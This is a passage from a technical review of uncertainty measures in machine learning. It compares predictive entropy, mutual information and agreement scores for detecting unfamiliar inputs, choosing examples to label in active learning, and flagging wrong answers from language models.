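Mukhoti and colleagues tested both measures on ensembles of five networks for the CIFAR datasets and three for ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
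|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-O | 51.2% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet (Wide-ResNet-50) | ImageNet-O | 51.8% | 58.0% |

Mutual information and predictive entropy are within a point of each other on the CIFAR collections, as the argument implies for data with few ambiguous images. Mutual information is clearly better on ImageNet-O, which shows objects from outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. But the ImageNet-O images were chosen because they were hard to detect from ResNet-50's highest probability. This handicaps any score closely related to that probability, including predictive entropy, so part of the gap is probably an artifact. Neither measure is much better than chance on ImageNet-O. A score based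 on the density of training images inside one network reached 59% and 63% with a single pass.

Switching to mutual information therefore does little harm with ensembles, and may help when many familiar inputs are ambiguous, but with MC dropout it often gave worse results. For CIFAR-10 networks shown house numbers, mutual information was 0.5 points behind predictive entropy in the ensembles and 4.6 points behind in the FD-Shifts dropout passes. The networks had different designs, so the choice between ensembles and dropout may not explain the whole difference, but the larger gap with dropout fits the earlier finding that dropout passes are too similar far from the training data.

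Andreas Kirsch (2021) raised the possibility, in an informal note, that mutual information can also fall because a model has become better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Some developers train networks on examples of unfamiliar inputs and teach them to spread their probability evenly over the classes. If every network in an ensemble learns this, they all give the same even spread, and an alarm based on mutual information would never sound.

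Features of the training data that are unrelated to the task can also affect mutual information on unfamiliar inputs. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, then showed them zeros. In some versions of the training data, the color of the image revealed the group. Networks trained with a strong color cue disagreed about most of the uncolored zeros, with mutual information near its maximum. Without the cue, mutual information varied widely from one zero to the next, and few zeros produced full disagreement. When the cue was a single colored pixel in every training image, the networks agreed again later in training. The zeros were equally unfamiliar each time, so a developer could not have used mutual information to tell how unfamiliar they were.

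### Unseen classes on ImageNet

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) ran the largest comparison of models on unseen classes, in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 publicly available classifiers that sort images into ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They took the unseen classes from the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000, removing any that overlapped with the usual 1,000. For example, they removed "bear" because it includes "brown bear", which is one of the usual classes.

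They then adjusted the difficulty to each classifier. For every unseen class, they measured the classifier's average confidence on 150 images and kept 50 others for testing. They sorted the classes by this confidence to form 11 levels of difficulty, each with 1,000 classes. At the hardest level, where the classifier's confidence on unseen classes was highest, detection fell to near chance for most models.

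Galil and colleagues tested MC dropout with 30 passes, using predictive entropy as the score. This detected unseen classes better than the highest probability from a single pass, especially at the easier difficulty levels. Because that comparison changes both the score and the number of passes, they also compared the method with the entropy of a single pass. The advantage was then slight at most levels, so much of the benefit came from using entropy and not from the 30 passes. They did not test mutual information or the variation ratio. They also rebuilt the difficulty levels for each score, based on which classes were hardest to detect with that score, so small differences between scores may partly reflect different test images.

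As in FD-Shifts, the choice of model made a large difference. More accurate classifiers were usually better at detecting unseen classes, with a rank correlation of 0.65. A group of vision transformers did best. The strongest version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, had no training on ImageNet's classes. It still beat 96% of the other models on average, but fell below the median at the hardest level.

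All 525 models classified more than half of the viceroy butterflies, an unseen class, as monarchs, a familiar one. The two species look almost identical, except that the viceroy has a black line across its hindwing. The members of an ensemble built from any of these models would therefore mostly have agreed on the wrong class.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Ranking is only part of the problem for a system that compares each score with a threshold chosen on old data. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $r$ the share of right predictions that the threshold accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong predictions that it accepts. Coverage $k$ and the error rate $e$ among accepted predictions are

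$$k = a\,r + (1-a)\,w, \qquad e = \frac{(1-a)\,w}{k}$$

A shift can change all three quantities on the right. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Data | $a$ | $r$ | $w$ | Coverage | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% | 3.6% |
| Shifted, scores behave as before | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Shifted, errors more confident | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% | 22.2% |

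In the middle row, the score separates right from wrong predictions as well as before, so its AUROC is unchanged. The error rate among accepted predictions still more than triples, because more of the predictions are wrong. In the last row, the wrong predictions have also become more confident. Coverage is only three points below its original value, so an operator who watched coverage alone would notice almost nothing while the error rate rose sixfold.

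Real networks drift in the same way, as the vote-count threshold in Weiss and Tonella's digit experiment did when the digits were corrupted. Jaeger and colleagues tried a stricter procedure on CIFAR-100. It picks the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the error rate below a target, here 15%, with a stated level of confidence. They used a score from an extra network trained to predict the chance of a right answer. The error rate stayed near or below the target on ordinary test images but exceeded it as the corruption grew stronger. Requiring more confidence when choosing the threshold leaves a larger margin below the target, but nobody can tell how large a margin is enough without knowing how large the shift will be.

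Converting scores into probabilities of error does not avoid the drift, because the conversion also comes from old data. Jaeger and colleagues fitted such a conversion for predictive entropy and mutual information, and used the highest probabilities as they were. The expected calibration errors for the CIFAR-10 networks were:

| Score | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | With house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
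| Highest probability, one pass | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Highest averaged probability, dropout | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Predictive entropy, dropout | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Mutual information, dropout | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Small gaps between the rows are unreliable because the scores were treated differently, but the change from left to right is large in every row. Averaging over dropout passes roughly halved the calibration error on corrupted images. It helped much less with house numbers, where the stated chance of being right was still off by nearly 50 percentage points on average.

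## Experiments on choosing which examples to label

Mutual information was often the weakest of the measures at catching errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. It should do best at choosing examples to label, because Houlsby and colleagues designed it for that task. In experiments it often beats random choice by a wide margin, but it rarely does clearly better than predictive entropy or the variation ratio. It can do worse than random choice when an expert labels examples in batches.

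### Scoring a pool of unlabelled examples

In pool-based active learning, researchers start with a small labelled set. They score the examples in the unlabelled pool, label the highest-scoring ones and retrain the model, then repeat these steps until the labelling budget runs out. They call the scoring rule an acquisition function and judge it by how many labels the model needs to reach a given accuracy.

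In theory, mutual information has an advantage when some examples are noisy, such as digits written so badly that experts split evenly between 1 and 7. Once the model has learned that these examples are ambiguous, their mutual information is near zero, but their predictive entropy and averaged variation ratio stay high, so choosing examples by either of those measures keeps using labels on them.

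This argument is about learning the model's parameters, but developers usually want the retrained model to make fewer errors. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish the two goals. Mutual information is the ideal score for choosing a single example to label when the goal is to learn as much as possible about the parameters. When the goal is fewer errors, the ideal score for that choice is the expected error reduction, which is how much the label should lower the retrained model's error, averaged over all inputs. Computing this exactly would usually mean retraining the model for every possible label of every candidate, or 500,000 times for 50,000 images in ten classes. The two scores can differ widely because an unusual example may reveal a lot about parameters that affect few other inputs.

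### Three measures on handwritten digits

In the best-known comparison, published in 2017, Gal and colleagues trained a small network on 20 MNIST digits. In each of 100 rounds, they then added the ten highest-scoring images and retrained the network. They used MC dropout for the passes. They also tested the standard deviation of the class probabilities across passes, averaged over the classes. The table shows how many labelled images the network needed, averaged over three repetitions.

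| Acquisition function | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| Mutual information (BALD) | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

All three main measures reached 5% error with less than half the labels that random choice needed. Their order is much less certain, because three repetitions are too few to tell whether a gap of 40 labels, or four rounds, is due to chance. In a test with 1,000 labels and a larger validation set, predictive entropy had a lower error than mutual information, 1.74% compared with 1.80%. The variation ratio had 1.64%, only 16 fewer errors than mutual information on 10,000 test images. MNIST also contains few ambiguous digits, so it is a poor test of mutual information's theoretical advantage.

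Training details can matter more than the choice among these measures. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) repeated the mutual information experiment with a different network and training settings, and needed a median of 250 labels to reach 5% error, 85 fewer than in the original experiment. The best and worst of the three measures in the original experiment differed by only 60 labels.

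The 2017 paper defines the variation ratio by averaged probabilities, so its good result is not evidence for counting votes. However, the paper's other main experiment, on photographs of skin lesions, raises doubt about whether the program used that definition. Gal and colleagues report that the variation ratio failed there because it gave every image in the pool the same score. They explain that the network gave malignant lesions only a slightly higher probability of being malignant than it gave benign ones. The averaged formula would turn slightly different probabilities into slightly different scores, whereas a vote count would give identical scores if every pass chose "benign".

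They therefore compared only mutual information with random choice on the lesions. Choosing by mutual information improved the network faster and selected more malignant images. After four rounds, the network did better than one trained on the entire pool. Gal and colleagues suggest that choosing by mutual information avoided images with conflicting labels, as the theory predicts. But the test set had only 200 images, results varied widely between two random splits of the data, and they did not test predictive entropy.

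They also repeated the digit experiment with dropout switched off after training, and accuracy was lower with all three measures. The comparison is uninformative for mutual information, because a single pass gives every image a score of zero. For the other two measures, some of the difference may come from better predictions rather than better choices of images to label, since the dropout version also averaged its predictions over several passes at test time.

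### Ensembles in place of dropout

*The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification* (Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, 2018) compared an ensemble of five networks with 25 dropout passes, using the vote variation ratio for both. It also tested the entropy of a single network. The CIFAR-10 experiments started with 500 labelled images and added 2,000 per round. The table shows the number of labels needed for 85% accuracy, averaged over five runs.

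| Model and score | Labels chosen by score | Labels chosen at random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, vote variation ratio | 7,053 | 9,613 | 27% |
| MC dropout, vote variation ratio | 9,888 | 13,248 | 25% |
| One network, entropy | 9,959 | 13,300 | 25% |

The ensemble needed far fewer labels than the other models, mostly because five averaged networks are more accurate than one. Even with randomly chosen images, it needed fewer labels than the others did with active learning. Active learning saved each model about a quarter of the labels it needed with random selection. At a target of 80% accuracy, the ensemble benefited more clearly, saving 22% of labels compared with 16% for dropout and 12% for the single network.

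To test whether the ensemble chose better images, Beluch and colleagues swapped the selected images between the two methods, this time using a smaller type of network. A dropout network trained on the ensemble's choices did almost as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on dropout's choices did little better than dropout, so the ensemble had chosen more useful images. The ensemble's advantage shrank when all five of its networks started from the same weights, and largely disappeared when they were as small as the thinned networks in dropout.

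With only five votes per image, many images tie, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Choosing images by these votes was still useful on a large set of eye photographs, about 19% of which showed diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral. After 21,000 labels, the ensemble had found about 75% of the diseased images in the training data and detected the disease with an AUROC of 98.3%. Random choice had found 31% of them and led to an AUROC of 96.5%. Beluch and colleagues found no benefit from using epistemic uncertainty alone with MC dropout.

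In *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, Pop and Fulop (2018) noticed that active learning with dropout selected some digits much more often than others, especially in the first rounds. A network trained on all of MNIST was not especially uncertain about these digits, so difficulty alone did not explain the imbalance. Three networks with dropout left on did better than three without it, which did better than one network with dropout. Each result was an average of only three runs.

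*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for adapting models that handle text and images, reports that active learning gave stronger evidence for Bayesian methods than earlier tests did. But it used mutual information for most of the Bayesian methods and predictive entropy for the single models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the measure.

### Near-duplicates in a batch

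Retraining after every label is slow, so developers usually have an expert label the highest-scoring examples in batches of, say, ten or a thousand. Near-identical images get near-identical scores, so a batch can fill with near-copies, and labeling a second copy adds little once the first is labeled.

Suppose a model has four equally likely passes. For image X, the first two passes give "dog" a probability of 100% and the other two give "cat" 100%, so its mutual information is 1 bit. An exact copy of X also scores 1 bit. For image Y, the first and third passes give "dog" 90% and the other two give "cat" 90%, so its mutual information is 0.53 bits. Choosing the two highest scores would select X and its copy, but labelling both provides only 1 bit because the first label reveals the second. Labelling X and Y provides 1.53 bits.

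BatchBALD measures the information from a whole batch of $b$ images:

$$I_{\text{batch}} = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{b} H\big(p_t^{(i)}\big)$$

The first term is the joint entropy of all the labels, and $p_t^{(i)}$ is the list of class probabilities that pass $t$ gives for image $i$. The program first picks the image with the highest mutual information, then repeatedly adds whichever image raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the resulting batch scores at least 63% as high as the best possible batch.

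Computing the joint entropy takes much more computation than scoring each image separately. Ten images with ten classes have ten billion possible combinations of labels, so the program samples combinations at random after about the first four images. It must also apply the same dropout masks to every image so that it can detect whether the passes that disagree about one image also disagree about another.

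To test the effect of copies, Kirsch and colleagues included each MNIST image three times, with slight random noise. With ten labels per round, mutual information did worse than random choice and the variation ratio did about as well as it, while BatchBALD kept its advantage. Mutual information also failed to beat random choice on EMNIST, a set of letters and digits in 47 classes, without added copies. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD lowered the median number of labels needed for 95% accuracy from 250 to 200. The 2017 comparison also added ten images per round, so its results may partly reflect how varied each measure's top ten images were.

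*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) compares several methods for choosing examples to label. Each experiment starts with 100 labels and adds ten batches of ten. PowerBALD adds randomness to the choice of high-scoring examples. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) measures how much information a label is expected to give about predictions on other inputs, rather than about the model's parameters.

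| Dataset | Highest mutual information | BatchBALD | PowerBALD | Highest EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 79.6 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| News articles | 77.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 69.6 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.4 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| Wildlife photographs | 74.4 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| Satellite images | 81.8 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 90.4 |

Adding randomness was at least as effective as BatchBALD on most of these datasets, with much less computation. EPIG did best on five of the six, even though it also selected the highest-scoring examples without checking for duplicates. This suggests that redundancy is only part of BALD's problem, and that information about the parameters is often the wrong target. On five tabular datasets, such as credit card records, the four methods differed little.

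### Labelling parts of an image

In segmentation, an expert must outline structures in each image, although most pixels are easy to classify. Li and Alstrøm (2020), in *On uncertainty estimation in active learning for image segmentation*, compared the averaged variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information on microscope images of glands and photographs of skin lesions. They tried labelling whole images and only the most uncertain square regions. Choosing regions cut the number of pixels to label by up to half. Mutual information reduced the number further on the skin lesions, but the choice of measure mattered much less than whether regions or whole images were labelled. Even the whole images with the highest scores consisted mainly of pixels for which the network's uncertainty was already fairly low.

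The 2025 benchmark *nnActive* covers three-dimensional medical scans. The table shows its results on heart scans with a large labelling budget. Scores are the average overlap between predicted and true outlines, where 100 is perfect. The query size is the amount labelled in each round.

| How the regions were chosen | Half query size | Standard size | Double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 87.7 | 87.5 | 86.7 |
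| Predictive entropy | 87.9 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| Random | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Random, weighted towards the structures | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |

Mutual information and predictive entropy performed almost equally well, and both clearly beat plain random choice. But most of that advantage disappeared when the comparison was random choice that favors the structures to be outlined. This method requires no uncertainty score, and it had the best average at the largest query size.

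### Noisy and ambiguous labels

The measures should differ most when noise varies from one input to another. *CAAL* (2026) tests this in regression, using simulated data on atmospheric particles. Choosing examples by total predictive entropy gave an $R^2$ of 0.725, where 1 is a perfect fit, and choosing by mutual information gave 0.741. Both beat training on the full dataset, which gave about 0.70. The *CAAL* method, which combines epistemic uncertainty with a check on the noise, reached 0.762.

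Werner and Schmidt-Thieme (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Distribution Disagreement*, tested three scores for total uncertainty (standard deviation, entropy and the likelihood of the most probable prediction) on four regression datasets. Two did significantly worse than the leading methods. Werner and Schmidt-Thieme attribute this to the scores mixing noise with what the model has not learned, and got the best results by measuring how far apart the distributions predicted by different dropout passes were.

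Paplhám and colleagues found a less encouraging result on image collections in which several people had labelled each image. They used the spread of these labels to calculate each model's regret, its expected error beyond that of the best possible prediction. Mutual information estimates this regret, so choosing images by the true regret shows how well a perfect estimate would perform.

On seven sets of images from areas such as microscopy and tree identification, choosing by true regret usually did about as well as random choice or worse. When the models trained on one label per image, it lowered average accuracy by a median of 4% relative to random choice. It beat random choice on a set of faces labelled with apparent ages. On both kinds of data, choosing by ordinary scores from the same network, such as predictive entropy, generally worked better than choosing by true regret.

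Paplhám and colleagues explain that regret measures the current model's error on one image, while the value of a label depends on how retraining changes predictions for all the others. A model can be badly wrong about an odd image even though labeling it would not improve predictions for the rest. Batch size may also have contributed, since the experiments on the seven image sets usually added the 500 highest-scoring images at once, without doing anything to avoid near-duplicates.

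## Experiments with sampled answers from language models

Answers sampled from a language model may differ only in wording, so a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing before measuring how much they disagree.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. It answers "Paris" three times, "Paris, France" twice, "It was Paris" once, "London" twice, "London, England" once and "Athens" once. These are six different texts but only three different answers, with Paris given six times, London three times and Athens once.

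| How the program counts | Largest share | Variation ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.45 bits |
| By meaning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.30 bits |

The variation ratio is the share of answers outside the largest group. Subtracting it from one gives the confidence score that researchers take from self-consistency, which is 0.6 here. The entropy over the groups is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues developed it in 2024 as a way to detect invented answers. The remaining 1.15 bits of the entropy over wordings come from differences in wording within each group, which don't affect whether the answer is right.

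A program usually forms the groups by passing pairs of answers to a smaller model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This rule can split answers that a person would treat as equal, since "Paris, France" implies "Paris" but "Paris" doesn't strictly imply "Paris, France". Such splits raise semantic entropy, while merging groups that differ in meaning lowers it.

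Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues describe two ways to compute semantic entropy. If the token probabilities are available, a program can add up the probabilities of the distinct answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. The discrete version needs only the texts and uses the share of answers in each group, as in the table. Predictive entropy for texts skips the grouping and averages the negative log probability of the sampled answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, and many programs compensate by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens. The adjusted values are not true probabilities, because they need not sum to one.

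The pairwise similarity score described earlier does not require grouping the answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested two versions of it among 24 methods that need only a model's outputs. They used four models and 500 questions from each of three open-ended sets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). Most of the sampling methods used five answers per question. Average similarity had an AUROC of 78.2% for finding wrong answers when it was based on an NLI model's judgments of the pairs, and 76.5% when it was based on vectors that represent each text's general meaning. Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can have similar vectors and still contradict each other on a name or a date.

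### Why one model gives no mutual information

A language model that answers the same question ten times uses the same weights each time, so every answer comes from one distribution $p$. The average over passes is also $p$, and mutual information is therefore

$$I = H(p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p) = 0$$

All 1.30 bits in the Olympics example are expected entropy. The standard reading would count them as aleatoric, although the question has a single correct answer that the model has not learned well. A program makes the opposite mistake if it treats each sampled answer as a pass that gives that answer a probability of 1. Expected entropy is then zero, and all 1.30 bits appear to be mutual information.

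Estimating the mutual information between a model's prediction and its weights requires predictions from different plausible weights. In practice, this means using several models or adding random noise to one model's weights. Some researchers vary the prompt instead. Wang and Zhang tested asking a model the original question and four rewordings, then measuring how well the answers agree. This method's average AUROC of 77.6% was no better than the best scores from repeating the original question.

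Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed another method in 2024. They ask a question again with the model's earlier answers in the prompt, and measure how strongly the later answers depend on the earlier ones. If a model switches to "London" after seeing "London" in the prompt, its knowledge is probably weak. The score is mutual information between answers, not between an answer and the model's weights. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested this score and five others on questions with several good answers.

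### How sampling temperature changes the scores

A higher sampling temperature usually increases entropy as well as the share of dissenting answers. Suppose the three cities are one-token answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. With an unlimited number of samples, the scores at other temperatures would be:

| Temperature | Variation ratio | Semantic entropy | Chance that two answers differ |
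|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.86 bits | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 1.10 bits | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.30 bits | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.50 bits | 0.63 |

Near a temperature of zero, the model gives its top answer every time and all three scores fall to zero. A threshold on any of them is therefore valid only at the temperature for which it was chosen. The mutual information between the answer and the weights is zero for a single model at every temperature. With several models, changing the temperature can raise or lower it, as temperature scaling did for a classifier's forward passes.

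Temperature can also change which answer is most common, because it acts on wordings rather than meanings. Suppose a model has one way of saying "Paris", with probability 0.4, and three ways of saying "London", each with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it answers "London" 60% of the time and "Paris" 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 favors the most likely wording, so "Paris" rises to 57% and "London" falls to 43%.

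This matters because many experiments judge one answer generated at a low temperature and measure its uncertainty with samples generated at a higher one (0.1 and 1.0 in Wang and Zhang). The judged answer may then belong to a minority group, so the more relevant score is the share of samples that disagree with it, like the variation ratio for the original prediction. Of the sampling methods Wang and Zhang tested, SelfCheckGPT, which measures how strongly the samples contradict the judged answer, had the highest average AUROC, at 78.3%. Average pairwise similarity, which ignores the judged answer, was only 0.1 points behind.

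### Agreement counts against entropy

With five answers, the count and the entropy can hardly disagree. There are only seven ways to divide five answers into groups:

| Group sizes | Variation ratio | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 3, 2 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 2.32 |

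With five answers per question, entropy never falls when the variation ratio rises. It only adds an order within two pairs of splits that have the same variation ratio. The two scores can rank questions in opposite orders only with six or more answers. For example, a split of three and three has a higher variation ratio than a split of four, one and one, but lower entropy.

*DISCOUQ* (Bo Jiang, 2026) computes both scores from the same five answers to each of 2,750 questions. The answers came from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, using five prompts that gave it different roles, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier. For the calibration error, the probability of being right is taken to be either the share of answers in the largest group or one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum.

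| Questions | AUROC, count | AUROC, entropy | Calibration error, count | Calibration error, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 64.7% | 64.7% | 0.095 | 0.338 |
| MMLU (three subjects) | 84.1% | 83.7% | 0.114 | 0.205 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.8% | 79.8% | 0.037 | 0.096 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.6% | 79.4% | 0.089 | 0.185 |

The count and the entropy score have the same AUROC on the yes-or-no questions, as they must with two classes, and almost the same AUROC elsewhere. Calibration is much worse for the entropy score because it is not on the scale of a probability. When four of five answers are "yes", the count gives a confidence of 80%, while the entropy score gives 28%.

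*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. For Mistral-7B, an agreement score had an average AUROC of 61.5% over eight tasks, compared with 58.4% for semantic entropy. But each score did better on four of the tasks, and the average gap falls to about one percentage point without HotpotQA, where agreement reached 71.1% and semantic entropy 52.6%.

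In Wang and Zhang's evaluation, semantic entropy averaged 76.1%, two points below the NLI-based average over pairs. Semantic entropy could take only seven values per question, while the pairwise score could take almost any value, so some of the pairwise score's advantage may come from breaking ties. None of these results is a reason to prefer entropy over counting the answers that agree.

### Repeated sampling in reasoning models

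Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so each extra sample takes a lot of computation. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra samples improve uncertainty estimates. They used three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks, allowing up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They compared agreement, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer, with the confidence the model states as a number beside its answer. They averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the plain average of the two signals. The table shows AUROC.

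| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6% | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Combined | 2 | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Combined | 8 | 88.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

A score combining agreement and stated confidence did better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This is probably partly because two samples can only agree or differ, so agreement alone leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence can then rank the tied questions. The exact weighting hardly mattered, as long as both signals had some weight.

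Del and colleagues write that agreement never overtook stated confidence within eight samples. That is true of the averages for the three groups of subjects, but their detailed results show that agreement did overtake it in competition mathematics, law, physics and engineering. In mathematics, agreement had an AUROC of 90.0%, against 81.7% for stated confidence, but this result is imprecise because it comes from only 60 problems. The law result, 66.8% against 59.4%, is more precise because it comes from 1,101 questions.

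They also ran gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning effort set to high and to low, and compared the scores at equal numbers of tokens. Agreement was a much weaker signal with long reasoning, possibly because the model tries several solutions while reasoning and discards most of them. Variation that would have appeared between short answers would then be resolved within each long one.

### Asking a model to compare its own answers

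Stated confidence can also draw directly on the sampled answers, as in *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026). A program groups the samples by meaning and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question, adding the option "None of the above". The model answers this question, and the confidence score is the probability it gives to the letter of the original answer. For the Olympics example, the options would be Paris, London, Athens and "None of the above".

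Cao and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With eight extra samples, AUROC was 92.4% to 94.0% on TriviaQA and 82.1% to 85.3% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The method beat a dozen others, including semantic entropy, for every model and dataset. Without grouping, every sample became its own option and AUROC on Natural Questions fell to between 74.1% and 78.7%, probably because options with the same meaning split the probability.

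The method's most practical advantage is that it needs few samples. With Qwen2.5-32B, it was competitive after two extra samples, whereas some other methods needed up to sixteen. The final multiple-choice step takes one token, so most of the computation goes into generating the samples.

The method's scores were also closer to real probabilities. Cao and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. On TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.072 to 0.118 for their method and 0.094 to 0.158 for semantic entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1, though rescaled entropy is again at a disadvantage in this test. Their method also needs the probability of the chosen letter, which providers of closed models often withhold.

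Wang and Zhang tested a related method that needs only the model's text output. The model lists several candidate answers with probabilities that must add up to 100%, including a share for "None of the above". With a single response, the method had an average AUROC of 77.1%, slightly higher than semantic entropy with five responses. Averaging over five responses raised the AUROC to 82.5%, close to the evaluation's best result of 82.6%.

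### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.98, ten samples all match about 82% of the time, which makes both the variation ratio and semantic entropy zero. Rules that stop sampling once a few answers match stop soonest on such questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such repeated wrong answers self-consistent errors and reports that all four types of detection method it tested performed poorly on them.

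In Bo Jiang's experiment, all five answers matched on 41% of the questions. Any score based on the votes gives those questions the same value, so its AUROC among them is exactly 50%.

Models from different developers often make different errors, so comparing their answers can expose a mistake that one of them repeats. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured $W$, the average dissimilarity between one model's own answers, and $X$, the average dissimilarity between its answers and those of the other models. They call $W$ aleatoric uncertainty and $X - W$ epistemic uncertainty, so the total is $X$. If a model always answers "London" and the others always answer "Paris", and the two count as entirely dissimilar, then $W$ is 0 and $X$ is 1.

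The difference $X - W$ can miss disagreement between models. Suppose one model splits its answers evenly between "London" and "Paris" and the others always answer "Paris". Two answers from the first model differ half the time, and so do an answer from the first model and one from any other model, so $X - W$ is zero. The total $X$ is 0.5, which still reflects the disagreement.

The experiments used ten tasks and ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five models. The table shows AUROC on seven of the tasks, averaged over the models.

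| Task | Within one model ($W$) | Across models ($X$) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.2% | 73.3% |
| CoQA | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| German–English translation | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60.3% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA | 77.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 53.3% | 55.7% |

Results on the other three tasks improved by 3 to 5 points. The gains on CoQA and translation are imprecise because each model made only three to nine errors on each task's 100 prompts. An individual model's score could also fall. On the mathematics problems, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the weaker ones lowered its AUROC from 72.7% to 62.6%.

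Comparing different models helped where repeated sampling from one model fails. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a model, the wrong ones had significantly higher $X - W$ than the right ones. Adding noise to one model's weights, instead of using different models, gave smaller gains overall, which resembles the earlier results for MC dropout.

Drawing more answers from one model did not close the gap between $W$ and $X$. On TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 answers raised the AUROC of $W$ by at most six points, and for every model $X$ still had a higher AUROC with only five answers. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because it was about 12 points on average in this experiment but 4 in the main results for the same task, both with ten answers.

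Five models need more memory or more loading time than one. Running them one after another on a single graphics processor took 392 seconds, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model. Running them in parallel on five processors took about 78 seconds.

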